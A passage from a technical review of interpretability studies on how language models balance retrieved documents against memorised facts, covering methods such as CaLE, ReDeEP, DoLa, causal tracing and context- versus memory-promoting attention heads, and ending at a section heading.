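Their own method, Context-aware Layer Enhancement (CaLE), keeps all the layers but strengthens one intermediate state. One version, amplification, multiplies the state at layer $l$ by a constant $\alpha$, which is 5 for CounterFact and 3 for the other datasets. The other adds a copy of that state to each of the next three layers for CounterFact, and to only the next layer for the other datasets. The final running sum then contains the chosen state several times, so the effect resembles amplification.

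Normalisation makes it easier to see what amplification does. Let $u$ be the sum of everything that the later layers add. Because the model rescales the total before producing its output,

$$\mathrm{Norm}(\alpha h_l + u) = \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(h_l + \frac{u}{\alpha}\right).$$

Multiplying the middle state by 5 is thus roughly the same as cutting the later layers' contributions to a fifth, though not exactly, because the later layers also read the amplified state, which changes what they add. As $\alpha$ grows, $u/\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, and the result approaches early exit at layer $l$. Yuan and colleagues prove that if the answer ranks first at that layer, enough amplification pushes its probability towards 1, but their proof leaves out the final normalisation. When the normalisation is included, amplification can raise the probability only as far as the lens reading at layer $l$.

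They choose the layer either by testing candidates on 500 labelled examples or, without labels, by picking the layer whose output distribution changes most when the document is present. The table shows accuracy on CounterFact, counting only exact matches as correct.

| CounterFact, % | Unmodified | Early exit | Added copies | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 54.32 | 70.76 | 74.86 | 74.98 |
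| Llama3.1-8B | 57.72 | 67.52 | 71.06 | 73.91 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 57.67 | 71.91 | 76.81 | 79.21 |

These gains are large, and they come from actual interventions. Early exit alone accounts for 80% of the improvement in Llama2-7B and about two thirds in the other two models, so something the final layers do on these prompts evidently reduces accuracy a lot. But amplification does better than early exit in every model, so late layers also contribute something useful. If they only replaced the document's answer with a memorised one, removing them should work at least as well as reducing their influence.

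Exact-match scoring may explain part of the gain. A model could reasonably continue "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with a phrase rather than the single word "French", and the scoring would count this as an error. If late layers help choose the wording of a sentence, weakening them would produce more bare answers and raise the score, even if the model's choice between document and memory stayed the same.

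The improvements are smaller on other datasets. Amplification raises Llama2-7B's exact-match score from 75.84% to 78.19% on NQ, and from 61.37% to 64.62% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The most relevant test is NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in each document with another name so that the document contradicts what a model is likely to have memorised. Llama2-7B's score on it rises from 53.73% to 63.83%, which is good evidence that the method can shift a model towards the document.

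Surprisingly, this result came from amplifying layer 15, which Yuan and colleagues found worked best for Llama2-7B on NQ-Swap. On NQ and CounterFact, the best layers were 26 and 25. Amplifying layer 26, which the label-free rule chose, gave only 58.78% accuracy on NQ-Swap. Layer 15 was also best for Mistral-7B and layer 19 for Llama3.1-8B, though Gemma 2 9B did best with a later layer than the rule chose. Amplifying layer 15 weakens everything after it, including the layers that, according to Sun, Xie and colleagues, integrate the document. In these conflicts, much of the competition with the document's answer therefore seems to enter in the middle of the network, well before the late rebound.

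A method can achieve comparable gains without relying on a theory about late layers. IRCAN, which strengthens individual neurons that respond to the document, raised Llama2-7B's score on CounterFact to 71.15%. With Gemma 2 9B on NQ-Swap, it scored 65.01%, compared with 63.03% for CaLE.

### Late feed-forward layers and hallucination

In *ReDeEP*, an older study from October 2024, Sun, Zang and colleagues proposed a specific cause within the late layers. They wanted to detect what they call RAG hallucinations, which are responses that contradict an accurate document or go beyond what it supports. They used the chat version of Llama2-7B and RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked the hallucinations in models' responses.

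They gave every generated token two kinds of score. The External Context Score measures how closely the token resembles the parts of the document to which a head attends. For each head, it takes the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights, averages their last-layer states into a vector $e$, and compares this with the last-layer state $x^L_n$ of the token being scored:

$$\mathcal E^{l,h}_n = \cos\big(e,\, x^L_n\big), \qquad e = \frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal I} x^L_j .$$

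$\mathcal I$ is the set of selected document tokens. The Parametric Knowledge Score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the logit-lens prediction:

$$\mathcal P^l_n = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x^{\mathrm{mid},l}_n)\,\Vert\,q(x^l_n)\big),$$

where $x^{\mathrm{mid},l}_n$ and $x^l_n$ are the token's states just before and just after the feed-forward part, and $q$ turns a state into probabilities through the lens. The Internal Knowledge Score in LFD follows almost the same recipe, so the two studies share an assumption: that a feed-forward layer which changes the prediction is supplying memorised facts.

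When context scores were averaged over whole responses, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads scored higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. Late feed-forward layers, by contrast, had higher parametric scores when the model hallucinated. Sun, Zang and colleagues called the layers most strongly associated with hallucination "Knowledge FFNs" and concluded that these layers add too much parametric knowledge to the residual stream.

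They also asked why context scores were low in hallucinated responses. In 77.5% of cases, the heads had attended to the right part of the document, as judged by GPT-4o, but the response did not include the information. This agrees with the late-shift account, in which document information enters the model and later fades.

To test causation, the researchers multiplied the outputs of five Knowledge FFNs by ten and measured how much less probable truthful responses became. The drop was much larger than when they did the same to neighbouring feed-forward layers. (A parallel test on attention heads gave a similar contrast.) The result shows that these five layers strongly influence the output. However, a tenfold increase pushes a model far outside its normal range, and distorting any influential layer's output would make good responses less likely, whether or not that layer stores facts.

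Sun, Zang and colleagues also compared hallucinated responses with truthful responses to questions that the model could answer even without a document. Parametric scores were lower for the truthful responses, where the model had the right fact in memory. The researchers see this as confirmation that too much parametric knowledge does harm. But the result is hard to reconcile with the score's name, because a measure of how much memorised knowledge a layer adds might be expected to rise when there is relevant knowledge to add. Uncertainty could explain the pattern just as well, because a model that has no good answer may keep revising its prediction until the last layers, and each revision would raise the score.

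ReDeEP, the detector that they built from these scores, subtracts weighted context scores from weighted parametric scores:

$$\mathcal H(t) = \sum_{l\in\mathcal F}\alpha\,\mathcal P^l_t - \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal A}\beta\,\mathcal E^{l,h}_t .$$

$\mathcal F$ is a chosen set of feed-forward layers and $\mathcal A$ a chosen set of heads that tend to copy text. A remedy called AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN) uses the same score while the model is writing, strengthening the selected heads and weakening the selected feed-forward layers whenever a token's score exceeds a threshold. On RAGTruth it multiplied the heads' outputs by 5 and the feed-forward outputs by 0.2. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the originals, and Sun, Zang and colleagues report that AARF reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent". Since AARF makes both changes at once, we can't credit its success to the weaker feed-forward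 layers alone.

The detector's results suggest that the parametric scores were less important than the context scores. The researchers report AUC, the chance that a random hallucinated response scores higher than a random truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama2-7B on RAGTruth, the token-level detector reached 0.733 with both scores, 0.723 with context scores alone, and 0.695 with parametric scores alone. The parametric score was weaker for all three models on this dataset, but on a second dataset, Dolly, it was stronger in half of the comparisons.

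The set of "knowledge" layers also varied between datasets. Sun, Zang and colleagues chose the number of feed-forward layers by tuning, and for Llama3-8B the best token-level detector used 30 layers on RAGTruth but only one on Dolly. The model has 32 layers, so a detector that uses 30 of them is not measuring something specific to the late ones.

### How ReDeEP held up in later work

ReDeEP became a standard point of comparison. Some researchers tested it more sceptically, and others extended it. *SEReDeEP* (2025), for example, rebuilt ReDeEP's two scores around semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning rather than exact wording.

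Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that RAGTruth mixes three kinds of task with very different rates of hallucination. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama2-7B's responses on data-to-text tasks, which turn structured data into prose, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. A rule that labels every data-to-text response a hallucination and every other response truthful reached an AUC of 0.712, close to ReDeEP's 0.733. Within each task, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.395 for data-to-text, 0.636 for question answering and 0.577 for summaries, so much of its overall success probably came from recognising the type of task.

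ReDeEP also transferred poorly between datasets. With Llama3-8B on Dolly, it scored 0.622 when its settings were tuned for Dolly, but 0.501, no better than chance, when they were tuned on RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues found that the other detectors they tested, including simple linear probes, also fell to near chance on unfamiliar data. Their results are therefore evidence against both ReDeEP and the broader hope of detecting hallucinations from internal states.

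*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) raises a different objection, which is that *ReDeEP* showed its scores were related to hallucination but did not check whether they measured the use of documents and memory. *LUMINA* replaces these scores with two new measures and derives conditions that valid measures should meet. Its measure of memory use is higher when the model's final prediction emerges only in late layers. One condition is that this measure should be higher when the model answers without documents than with them, and this held in all four models tested.

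This is an improvement in method, but passing such a test is necessary, not sufficient. Without a document, a model may also settle on its words later because the task is harder. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found a related problem by changing facts in retrieved passages to see which answers changed with them. The best detector measured what a model knew rather than what it had used.

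*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that feed-forward layers are harmful. It examines the internal states of Llama models as they write citation numbers in long reports. Dassen and colleagues measured the size of each feed-forward update directly, as the length of the vector that the layer adds, because they consider the logit lens an unreliable guide to the residual stream. The updates were larger for correct citations than for incorrect ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layers may be confirming what the model has read.

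A large update may not change the predicted word much, so their measure and ReDeEP's could both be accurate. Writing a citation number is also an unusual task, but if strong feed-forward activity accompanies correct citations, it can't be a general sign that memory is overriding the document.

### A remedy that works in the opposite direction

The belief that late layers add memorised facts goes back to work on models that were given no documents. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used early exit to get predictions from many layers of the original LLaMA-7B and compared each with the final prediction. For easy tokens, such as "was" or words repeated from the question, the prediction settled by the middle of the network. For names and dates that the model had to recall, such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" in an answer about Nigeria's first Nobel laureate, the prediction was still changing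 in the last few layers. The researchers took this as a sign that late layers add facts.

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, tries to amplify that late contribution. At every step it selects the earlier layer $M$, from a range of candidates, whose prediction differs most from that of the final layer $N$. It then scores each token $t$ by

$$\log q_N(t) - \log q_M(t),$$

so a token gains if its probability has risen between the two layers. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may give "Seattle" a high probability at every depth, while the correct "Olympia" becomes more probable only towards the end. The subtraction favours Olympia. A filter removes every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the highest one, since otherwise an absurd word could win by rising from almost nothing to very little.

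Chuang and colleagues report gains of 12 to 17 percentage points for LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. LLaMA-7B improved from 60.1% to 64.1% on StrategyQA but fell from 10.8% to 10.5% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

LFD adds a middle layer's log-probabilities to the final ones, and DoLa subtracts them. LFD selects that layer from the second half of the network, and DoLa worked best on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA when it did the same. Both methods improve accuracy on their own tests, although LFD weakens the late layers' influence and DoLa strengthens it. Better accuracy is therefore not enough to prove that the late layers have too much or too little influence.

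The two results are compatible if late layers add memorised facts. Without a document, those facts are all the model has, but with a good document they may interfere with it. If so, DoLa should make answers worse when the document contains the answer, a prediction that a gain for LFD or CaLE alone does not test. Sun, Xie and colleagues ran this comparison on four models and four datasets, with DoLa as a baseline. DoLa did worse than greedy decoding in eleven of the sixteen cases, better in four and the same in one.

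This is some of the better evidence for a late return to memory, because it shows the effect of an intervention and the theory predicts the direction of that effect. But on NQ, DoLa slightly improved Llama2-7B, from 57.45% to 58.09%, and Mistral-7B, from 61.30% to 61.42%. DeepSeek-7B lost the most, falling from 52.50% to 37.55% on NQ and from 82.33% to 50.33% on RGB. Fusing random layers had also hurt that model, so the logit lens may just decode its middle layers poorly, in which case both adding and subtracting the decoded outputs would do harm.

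## The view that the document suppresses recall early

The experiments described so far tested for memory mainly in the late layers, near the output. Other researchers have studied the tokens that name the entity a question asks about, such as "Monterey Pop" in the guitar question. Recall of a fact usually begins at those tokens, many layers before the answer appears. If a document interferes with recall there, the memorised answer never becomes a strong competitor, and the late layers have much less memorised information to draw on.

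### How a model recalls a fact without a document

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal, and the model predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model largely lost track of what the sentence was about. The third run kept the noise but restored one internal vector $h$ to its value from the first run. The indirect effect of $h$ is the probability of the answer $o$ that this brings back:

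$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P(o \mid \text{noise},\ h\ \text{restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noise}).$$

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall the subject's properties at its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end.

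Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined both steps more closely in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and measured what share of the top 50 words also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share was close to 50% by the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Cancelling ten early feed-forward layers at that token cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

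The state of the subject's last token therefore holds many facts, and the model still has to select one. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last prompt token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the queries, at least one attention update at the last token had the model's answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state before an attention head raised it to first, so the heads do more than copy.

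Researchers call this the two-step account of recall, in which feed-forward layers enrich the entity's tokens and attention then extracts the required fact. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tests on 17 models and found this pattern in the GPT family and most Llama models. In Qwen models, however, early attention at the subject's last token also contributed a great deal, in some tests more than the feed-forward layers. An experiment that disables only feed-forward layers could therefore miss part of a Qwen model's recall.

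### First signs that a document reduces recall

In June 2024, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues applied causal tracing to prompts with documents in *From RAGs to rich parameters*. They tested Llama-2-7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, using short passages written by GPT-4 that contained the correct answer exactly once. In Llama-2-7B, adding the passage reduced the indirect effect of feed-forward layers at the question's last subject token from 0.2 to 0.0375, on a sample of 50 prompts. Stopping the last prompt token from attending to the subject in the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5% in both models. Wadhwa and colleagues concluded that the models take a "shortcut", copying from the document and hardly using memory.

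The size of the effect is uncertain. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the work from October 2024, gives a tenfold drop for Llama 2 instead of a fivefold one, and a 35-fold drop for Phi-2. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the researchers added noise only to the subject when there was no document, but to both the subject and the document when there was one. A restored vector then had to offset much more noise, so its effect might have shrunk even if the model had recalled the fact as usual. The passages also gave the correct answer, so they normally didn't conflict with the memorised fact.

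Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, did create conflicts. They studied Atlas, a model whose developers had trained it together with its search component. It also has a separate encoder that reads the document before a decoder writes the answer, unlike the decoder-only models in the rest of this field. They kept only questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a document, then replaced the answer in the document with another name and measured

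$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{replacement answer})}{P(\text{true answer})}.$$

Atlas mostly switched to the replacement, but this depended on what the rest of the sentence was about. When asked for the capital of Sweden, it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95 if the document stated that Milan became the official capital of Sweden in 1634. When the document ended with "Italy" instead, it answered "Stockholm".

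To find out how Atlas makes this distinction, Farahani and Johansson added noise to the document's subject tokens ("Sweden") or to the words expressing the relation ("official capital of"). Both kinds of token had a similar influence on whether the model copied from the document. Their effects appeared in the early layers, and the answer tokens became important in later ones. Farahani and Johansson interpreted this as the model first checking whether the document was relevant, then copying from it. They warned that Atlas had learned during training to handle poor documents, and that an ordinary language model with a document in its prompt might behave differently.

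These two studies established that a document can greatly reduce a model's use of memory, but neither tested whether this happens because attention to the document stops the feed-forward layers from recalling a fact.

### Entities in words and in pictures

In September 2026, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick tested this in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* using vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. These models convert a picture into a series of vectors that take the place of ordinary tokens in the prompt. The researchers could therefore ask about the same entity by name or by picture while leaving the document unchanged. For example, the document might place the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, and the question would either name the tower or show a photograph of it.

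The researchers compiled 37,970 pairs of an entity and a false statement about it: 2,856 about celebrities, 16,230 about buildings and 18,884 about artworks. For each model, they kept only the pairs where it could identify the entity in the picture and recall the true fact from both the name and the picture, so a failure to recognise the entity or a missing fact can't explain the results. This left between just over 1,000 and 2,600 pairs per model. A Llama 3 model then judged whether each answer matched the memorised fact, the document or neither.

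The most extreme result came from asking Gemma-3-12B which country a building is in. The model gave its memorised answer in 2.23% of cases (5 of 224) when the question named the building, and in 83.04% (186 of 224) when the question showed a picture of it. The table gives the percentage of memorised answers for the three relations with the largest gaps, first for named entities and then for pictured ones.

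| Named → pictured, % | Celebrity's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 → 24.6 | 2.2 → 83.0 | 5.6 → 37.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.6 → 13.2 | 3.6 → 2.9 | 13.1 → 6.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.9 → 77.2 | 88.8 → 98.9 | 25.9 → 74.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 59.8 → 74.5 | 91.1 → 98.3 | 37.4 → 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 → 60.7 | 21.8 → 34.8 | 4.0 → 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.0 → 59.9 | 80.9 → 83.4 | 24.2 → 63.6 |
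| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.4 → 21.6 | 35.2 → 55.5 | 14.5 → 24.5 |

Models can still answer from memory when the entity is clearly named. Both Ministral models and Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave the memorised country instead of the document's for more than 80% of named buildings. The prompts may have encouraged this, since a sample prompt in the paper tells the model to use both the context and its own knowledge. Whatever suppresses recall in Gemma-3-12B must be much weaker in some models, or less effective against well-known facts.

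### Disabling recall at the entity's tokens

Paraselli and colleagues then intervened in the smallest model of each family, on the three relations in the table. They measured each model's preference with the margin

$$M = \log P(\text{memorised answer}) - \log P(\text{contextual answer}),$$

which is positive when the model favours memory.

In the first experiment, they disabled the feed-forward layers at the entity's tokens, five consecutive layers at a time. When the question showed the entity in a picture, this made the models rely much more on the document. The effect was largest in the early layers for Gemma and Qwen, and around layers 9 to 14 for Ministral. It was much smaller when the question gave the entity's name. The feed-forward layers thus seem to supply the memorised answer for pictured entities, but to contribute little for named ones.

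There are two possible reasons for this. Recall from a name might always be weaker, so the document's information easily outweighs it, or it might be strong by default but weaken when the entity's tokens attend to a document that contradicts it. To find out which, the researchers stopped the entity's tokens from attending to the document in all layers from the first up to a cutoff. They left every other attention path intact, so the last prompt token could still attend directly to the document's answer.

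The models shifted strongly toward memory for named entities but only slightly for pictured ones. Paraselli and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the block still in place, but replaced the feed-forward outputs at the entity's tokens with those from a normal run, in which the tokens could attend to the document. This removed most of the shift for named entities. Attention to the document therefore affects the answer largely by changing the later feed-forward outputs at the entity's tokens.

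This is the best evidence for early suppression because it identifies a causal path. It also shows that the choice between the document's answer and the memorised one doesn't depend only on what the last token attends to. In the blocked run, the last token could attend to "Tokyo" just as before, yet the model's output shifted toward the memorised answer.

The masking experiment fits two explanations. With the document in view, the feed-forward layers might stop recalling the true location, or they might start to reinforce "Tokyo", which attention has just brought in. Restoring their normal outputs would cancel the shift in both cases. But if these layers were strongly promoting "Tokyo", disabling them in the first experiment should have pushed named entities toward memory, and it had little effect. Suppression is therefore the better explanation, although the researchers found hints that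 small groups of layers in Gemma promote the document's answer.

In many cases the move toward memory was greatest when the block extended to about the middle of the network, and extending it into the later layers slightly reduced the preference for memory. This bears on the late-shift view because it suggests that late attention to the document may sometimes promote the memorised answer. Paraselli and colleagues hypothesise, but didn't separately test, that the document's own mention of the entity also goes through enrichment. The tokens for "Eiffel Tower" in the false sentence could come to hold the true location, and a late layer that attends to them would then pick up a memorised fact from the document's tokens.

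### Why recall escapes when the entity is in a picture

When the document and the question both contain the name "Eiffel Tower", attention can match the two in the first few layers. The false statement then reaches the question's entity tokens before the feed-forward layers have finished recalling facts about the tower. If the question uses a picture instead, attention can't make this match at first, because the picture's vectors come to resemble the corresponding words only gradually as they pass through the layers. By the time the model can connect the picture with the name in the document, the feed-forward layers have already added the memorised location to the residual stream.

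If delay is the cause, giving the model a picture that it has already recognised should restore suppression. Paraselli and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which feeds a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one so that the model can process it again. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had used the technique on questions that need two facts in sequence. Paraselli and colleagues saved the picture's states from a layer in the second half of the network and inserted them at the first layer.

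Memorised answers became much less common in all three models, falling close to the level for named entities. Gemma reached that level with states from about the middle of the network, while Ministral did so only with later ones. The saved states came from a run without the false document, so they had already passed through the layers that recall facts and might be expected to carry more of the memorised answer. This makes the shift toward the document more convincing. States from the very last layers are less informative, because with those states the models began giving answers that matched neither source.

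The idea of slow recognition comes from Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*. They found that 11 of 14 vision-language models answered factual questions less accurately when given a picture of the entity than the same model, or its text-only counterpart, did when given the name. In three LLaVA models, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model, a linear probe couldn't reliably identify the pictured entity until the middle or late layers. By then the state had passed the early feed-forward layers, and recall often failed.

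This does not fit the newer study neatly. Late recognition makes the LLaVA models fail to recall facts, whereas in Paraselli and colleagues' account it makes memorised facts prevail. Venhoff and colleagues also found high probe accuracy from the first layers onward in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the models in which Paraselli and colleagues think recognition is slow. Both models also used early feed-forward layers to recall facts about pictures.

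The findings can be reconciled if these two models recognise the picture early enough for recall but too late, or too imprecisely, to match it to a name in the document. The probes had to distinguish only 50 ImageNet classes, which are kinds of things rather than individual landmarks or people. They also show that the information is present, but not that it has the same form as a name. The timing that matters may therefore be when the representations of the picture and the name agree, rather than when the model recognises the picture.

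Another experiment by Paraselli and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the entity's name in the document with a picture, so that the document stated that "the entity pictured" is in Tokyo. Every model then gave more memorised answers to questions that named the entity. The models gave fewer when the question showed the same picture, close to the original level for named entities. A different picture of the same entity reduced memorised answers less. Suppression thus seems to depend on a close match between the entity in the question and the one in the document, much as Atlas copied an answer only when the document mentioned the right subject.

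Asking the models to identify the entity and reason before answering didn't remove the gap. It stayed at 27 percentage points for Qwen and 31 for Ministral. It shrank to 16 for Gemma, but mainly because the model gave more memorised answers about named entities.

### Models and facts without a gap

Gemma-3-27B was the only model with little or no gap on every relation. On the artists of artworks, it gave fewer memorised answers for pictures than for names. When Paraselli and colleagues repeated their experiments on it, disabling the feed-forward layers had only a small effect, and blocking attention to the document shifted answers toward memory for both named and pictured entities. The larger Gemma therefore seems to suppress recall for both. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B still had a gap of 20 points on building locations.

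Birth years fit the theory less well. Most models almost always gave the document's year, whether the question named the person or showed a picture. Gemma-3-12B gave its memorised year in 2.94% of cases for both kinds of question, although the researchers had kept only people whose birth year it could recall. Disabling feed-forward layers didn't make the model give the document's year more often for either kind, so there was no sign that recall had escaped suppression, even with pictures. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that models may store birth years differently. In any case, a document can evidently override a memorised fact without the mechanism they identified for occupations, locations and artists.

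### How often models follow a single document

Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026) measured behaviour in larger, widely used models by putting one sentence with a false answer before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document. But most models followed the sentence even on the best-known subjects, where they were most likely to have memorised an answer.

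The study distinguishes three regimes: the model sees only the contradicting document, it has already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, or the instructions state which source to use. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence. "Obscure" questions are the third whose subjects have the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" questions are the third whose subjects have the most. The last column covers 100 questions from all three levels of fame.

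| Followed the document, % | Document alone, obscure | Document alone, famous | After the model's own answer, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

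The first two columns fit the view that a document usually suppresses recall, with Llama 4 Maverick as a partial exception. However, Jeripity Venkata didn't examine hidden states, so these figures could also mean that the models recalled the fact fully and discarded it later. The lower figures in the third column are weak evidence about memory because the prompt in that test includes the model's earlier answer, which the model can copy instead of recalling it again.

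In the last column, the document is still in the prompt, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly ignore it. When told to use only the document, all five models did so every time. If attention to a document suppresses recall, that suppression must also depend on the instructions. This is possible in principle, because the instruction came before the question in these prompts, so the entity's tokens could attend to it. But a choice between the two answers after both have formed would explain the result equally well.

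The two studies also used different prompts. Paraselli and colleagues' prompts invited the model to use its own knowledge, while Jeripity Venkata's simplest prompt gave no instruction. This difference, rather than how the models' layers work, could explain some of why Ministral tended to keep its memorised answers and Claude tended to follow the document.

### Where the early and late accounts conflict

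Paraselli and colleagues intervened at the question's entity tokens, whereas two other studies (Yeh and Li; Sun, Xie and colleagues) took measurements at the last prompt token. A model could weaken recall at the entity tokens and still shift toward memory at the last token.

The two accounts are easiest to combine when the document agrees with memory, as the Hendrix passage does. If only a contradiction triggers suppression, recall should proceed normally at the tokens for "Monterey Pop", and attention can bring the result to the end of the prompt. The final state could then come to resemble the no-document state without any late layer overruling the document. In most of Yeh and Li's TriviaQA questions, the document agreed with memory. However, Wadhwa and colleagues found less recall even with documents that gave the correct answer, although their uneven use of noise makes this hard to judge.

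The accounts conflict more directly when the document contradicts a memorised fact. If the early layers have kept that fact out of the entity's tokens, later attention can't retrieve it from there, so a late return toward the fact would need another source. One candidate is the late feed-forward layers to which *ReDeEP* attributes hallucinations. Another is the attention heads themselves. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. Such a head needs only the identity of the entity, which suppression may leave intact. A third possible source is the document's mention of the entity, if the hint from the masking experiment is right.

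Prompt order also limits the early account. Tokens can't attend to later text, so a document can suppress recall at the question's entity tokens only if it comes before the question. If the question comes first, those tokens recall the fact exactly as they would without a document, and any suppression must happen elsewhere, perhaps where the document or a later part of the prompt repeats the entity's name.

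Repeating Paraselli and colleagues' masking experiment, which stopped the entity's tokens from attending to a contradicting document, could test the two accounts together if it also measured how far the last prompt token moves toward its no-document state in each layer. With suppression blocked, the late movement should become stronger if it draws on facts recalled at the entity's tokens, and stay about the same if the late layers supply those facts themselves.

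## The view that late layers make the winning answer readable

In the third account, late layers make the winning answer readable without favouring either source, so which source wins depends on the prompt. This view came from research finding that some attention heads promote the document's answer while others, often in nearby layers, promote the memorised one.

### Context heads and memory heads

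In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement followed by a question about the same fact: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They combined 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 such prompts. Pythia-1.4b, a base model with 24 layers of 16 heads each, gave the contextual answer (London) 26% of the time and the memorised answer (Warsaw) 43% of the time.

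To find the heads responsible, they applied the output matrix to each head's contribution at the last prompt token:

$$D_h = (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}) \cdot \mathrm{out}_h .$$

Here $\mathrm{out}_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream, and $u_{\text{London}}$ and $u_{\text{Warsaw}}$ are the rows of $W_U$ that produce the two cities' scores. $D_h$ is positive for context heads, which promote the document's answer, and negative for memory heads, which promote the memorised answer. It measures only a head's direct effect on the output, not what later layers do with its vector.

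The researchers then multiplied one head's value vectors (the $W_V x_j$ in the attention formula) by a constant $\alpha$, which scales the head's whole output equally. For a memory head in layer 15, setting $\alpha$ to −0.7 raised contextual answers to 86.2% and cut memorised answers to 4%. A negative factor makes the head subtract what it would normally add, so this shows how far one head can push the answer rather than how much it usually contributes. Amplifying the same head raised memorised answers only to 50%.

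This memory head seems to specialise in geography, because the words it promotes most strongly are mostly geographical. On CounterFact, whose facts cover many subjects, the same setting reduced both contextual and memorised answers and produced more invalid ones.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how the two answers reach the last prompt token in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They blocked this token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time, across several neighbouring layers. Information about what the question asked for reached the token first, followed by the country's name, and an answer arrived only in the middle to late layers. When the model was going to answer from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the memorised answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made that answer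 less likely. The second result supports Paraselli and colleagues' hypothesis that a document's own mention of an entity can supply a memorised fact about it.

In the late layers of GPT-2 XL, attention contributed most to the answer. Zeroing feed-forward outputs changed the answer's probability considerably in the early layers but had little or no effect in the late ones. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal in *ReDeEP* that late feed-forward layers add too much memorised knowledge, although GPT-2 XL is much older than the Llama models in that study.

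To rank individual heads, Jin and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head. They first saved every head's output on the original prompt and on a copy with an "unknown" token in place of the false capital. They then ran the original prompt again, replacing one head's output with its output from the copy and holding all the other heads at their original outputs. If the model's preference for the contextual answer fell, that head had been promoting that answer. To make the model favour one source, they pruned the heads that worked against it by setting those heads' outputs to zero.

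On questions about world capitals, pruning heads could raise either the share of memorised answers, from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share of contextual answers, from 50.3% to 88.8%, averaged over eight models. Pruning the heads identified using the capitals questions also affected answers about official languages, though less strongly. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of memorised answers to the language questions from 42.2% to 74.4%.

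Another experiment complicates the division of heads into two kinds. When the prompt contained both the true statement and the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true, memorised answer 97.6% of the time, but mostly by copying it from the prompt rather than recalling it from the country's name.

### Heads that switch roles

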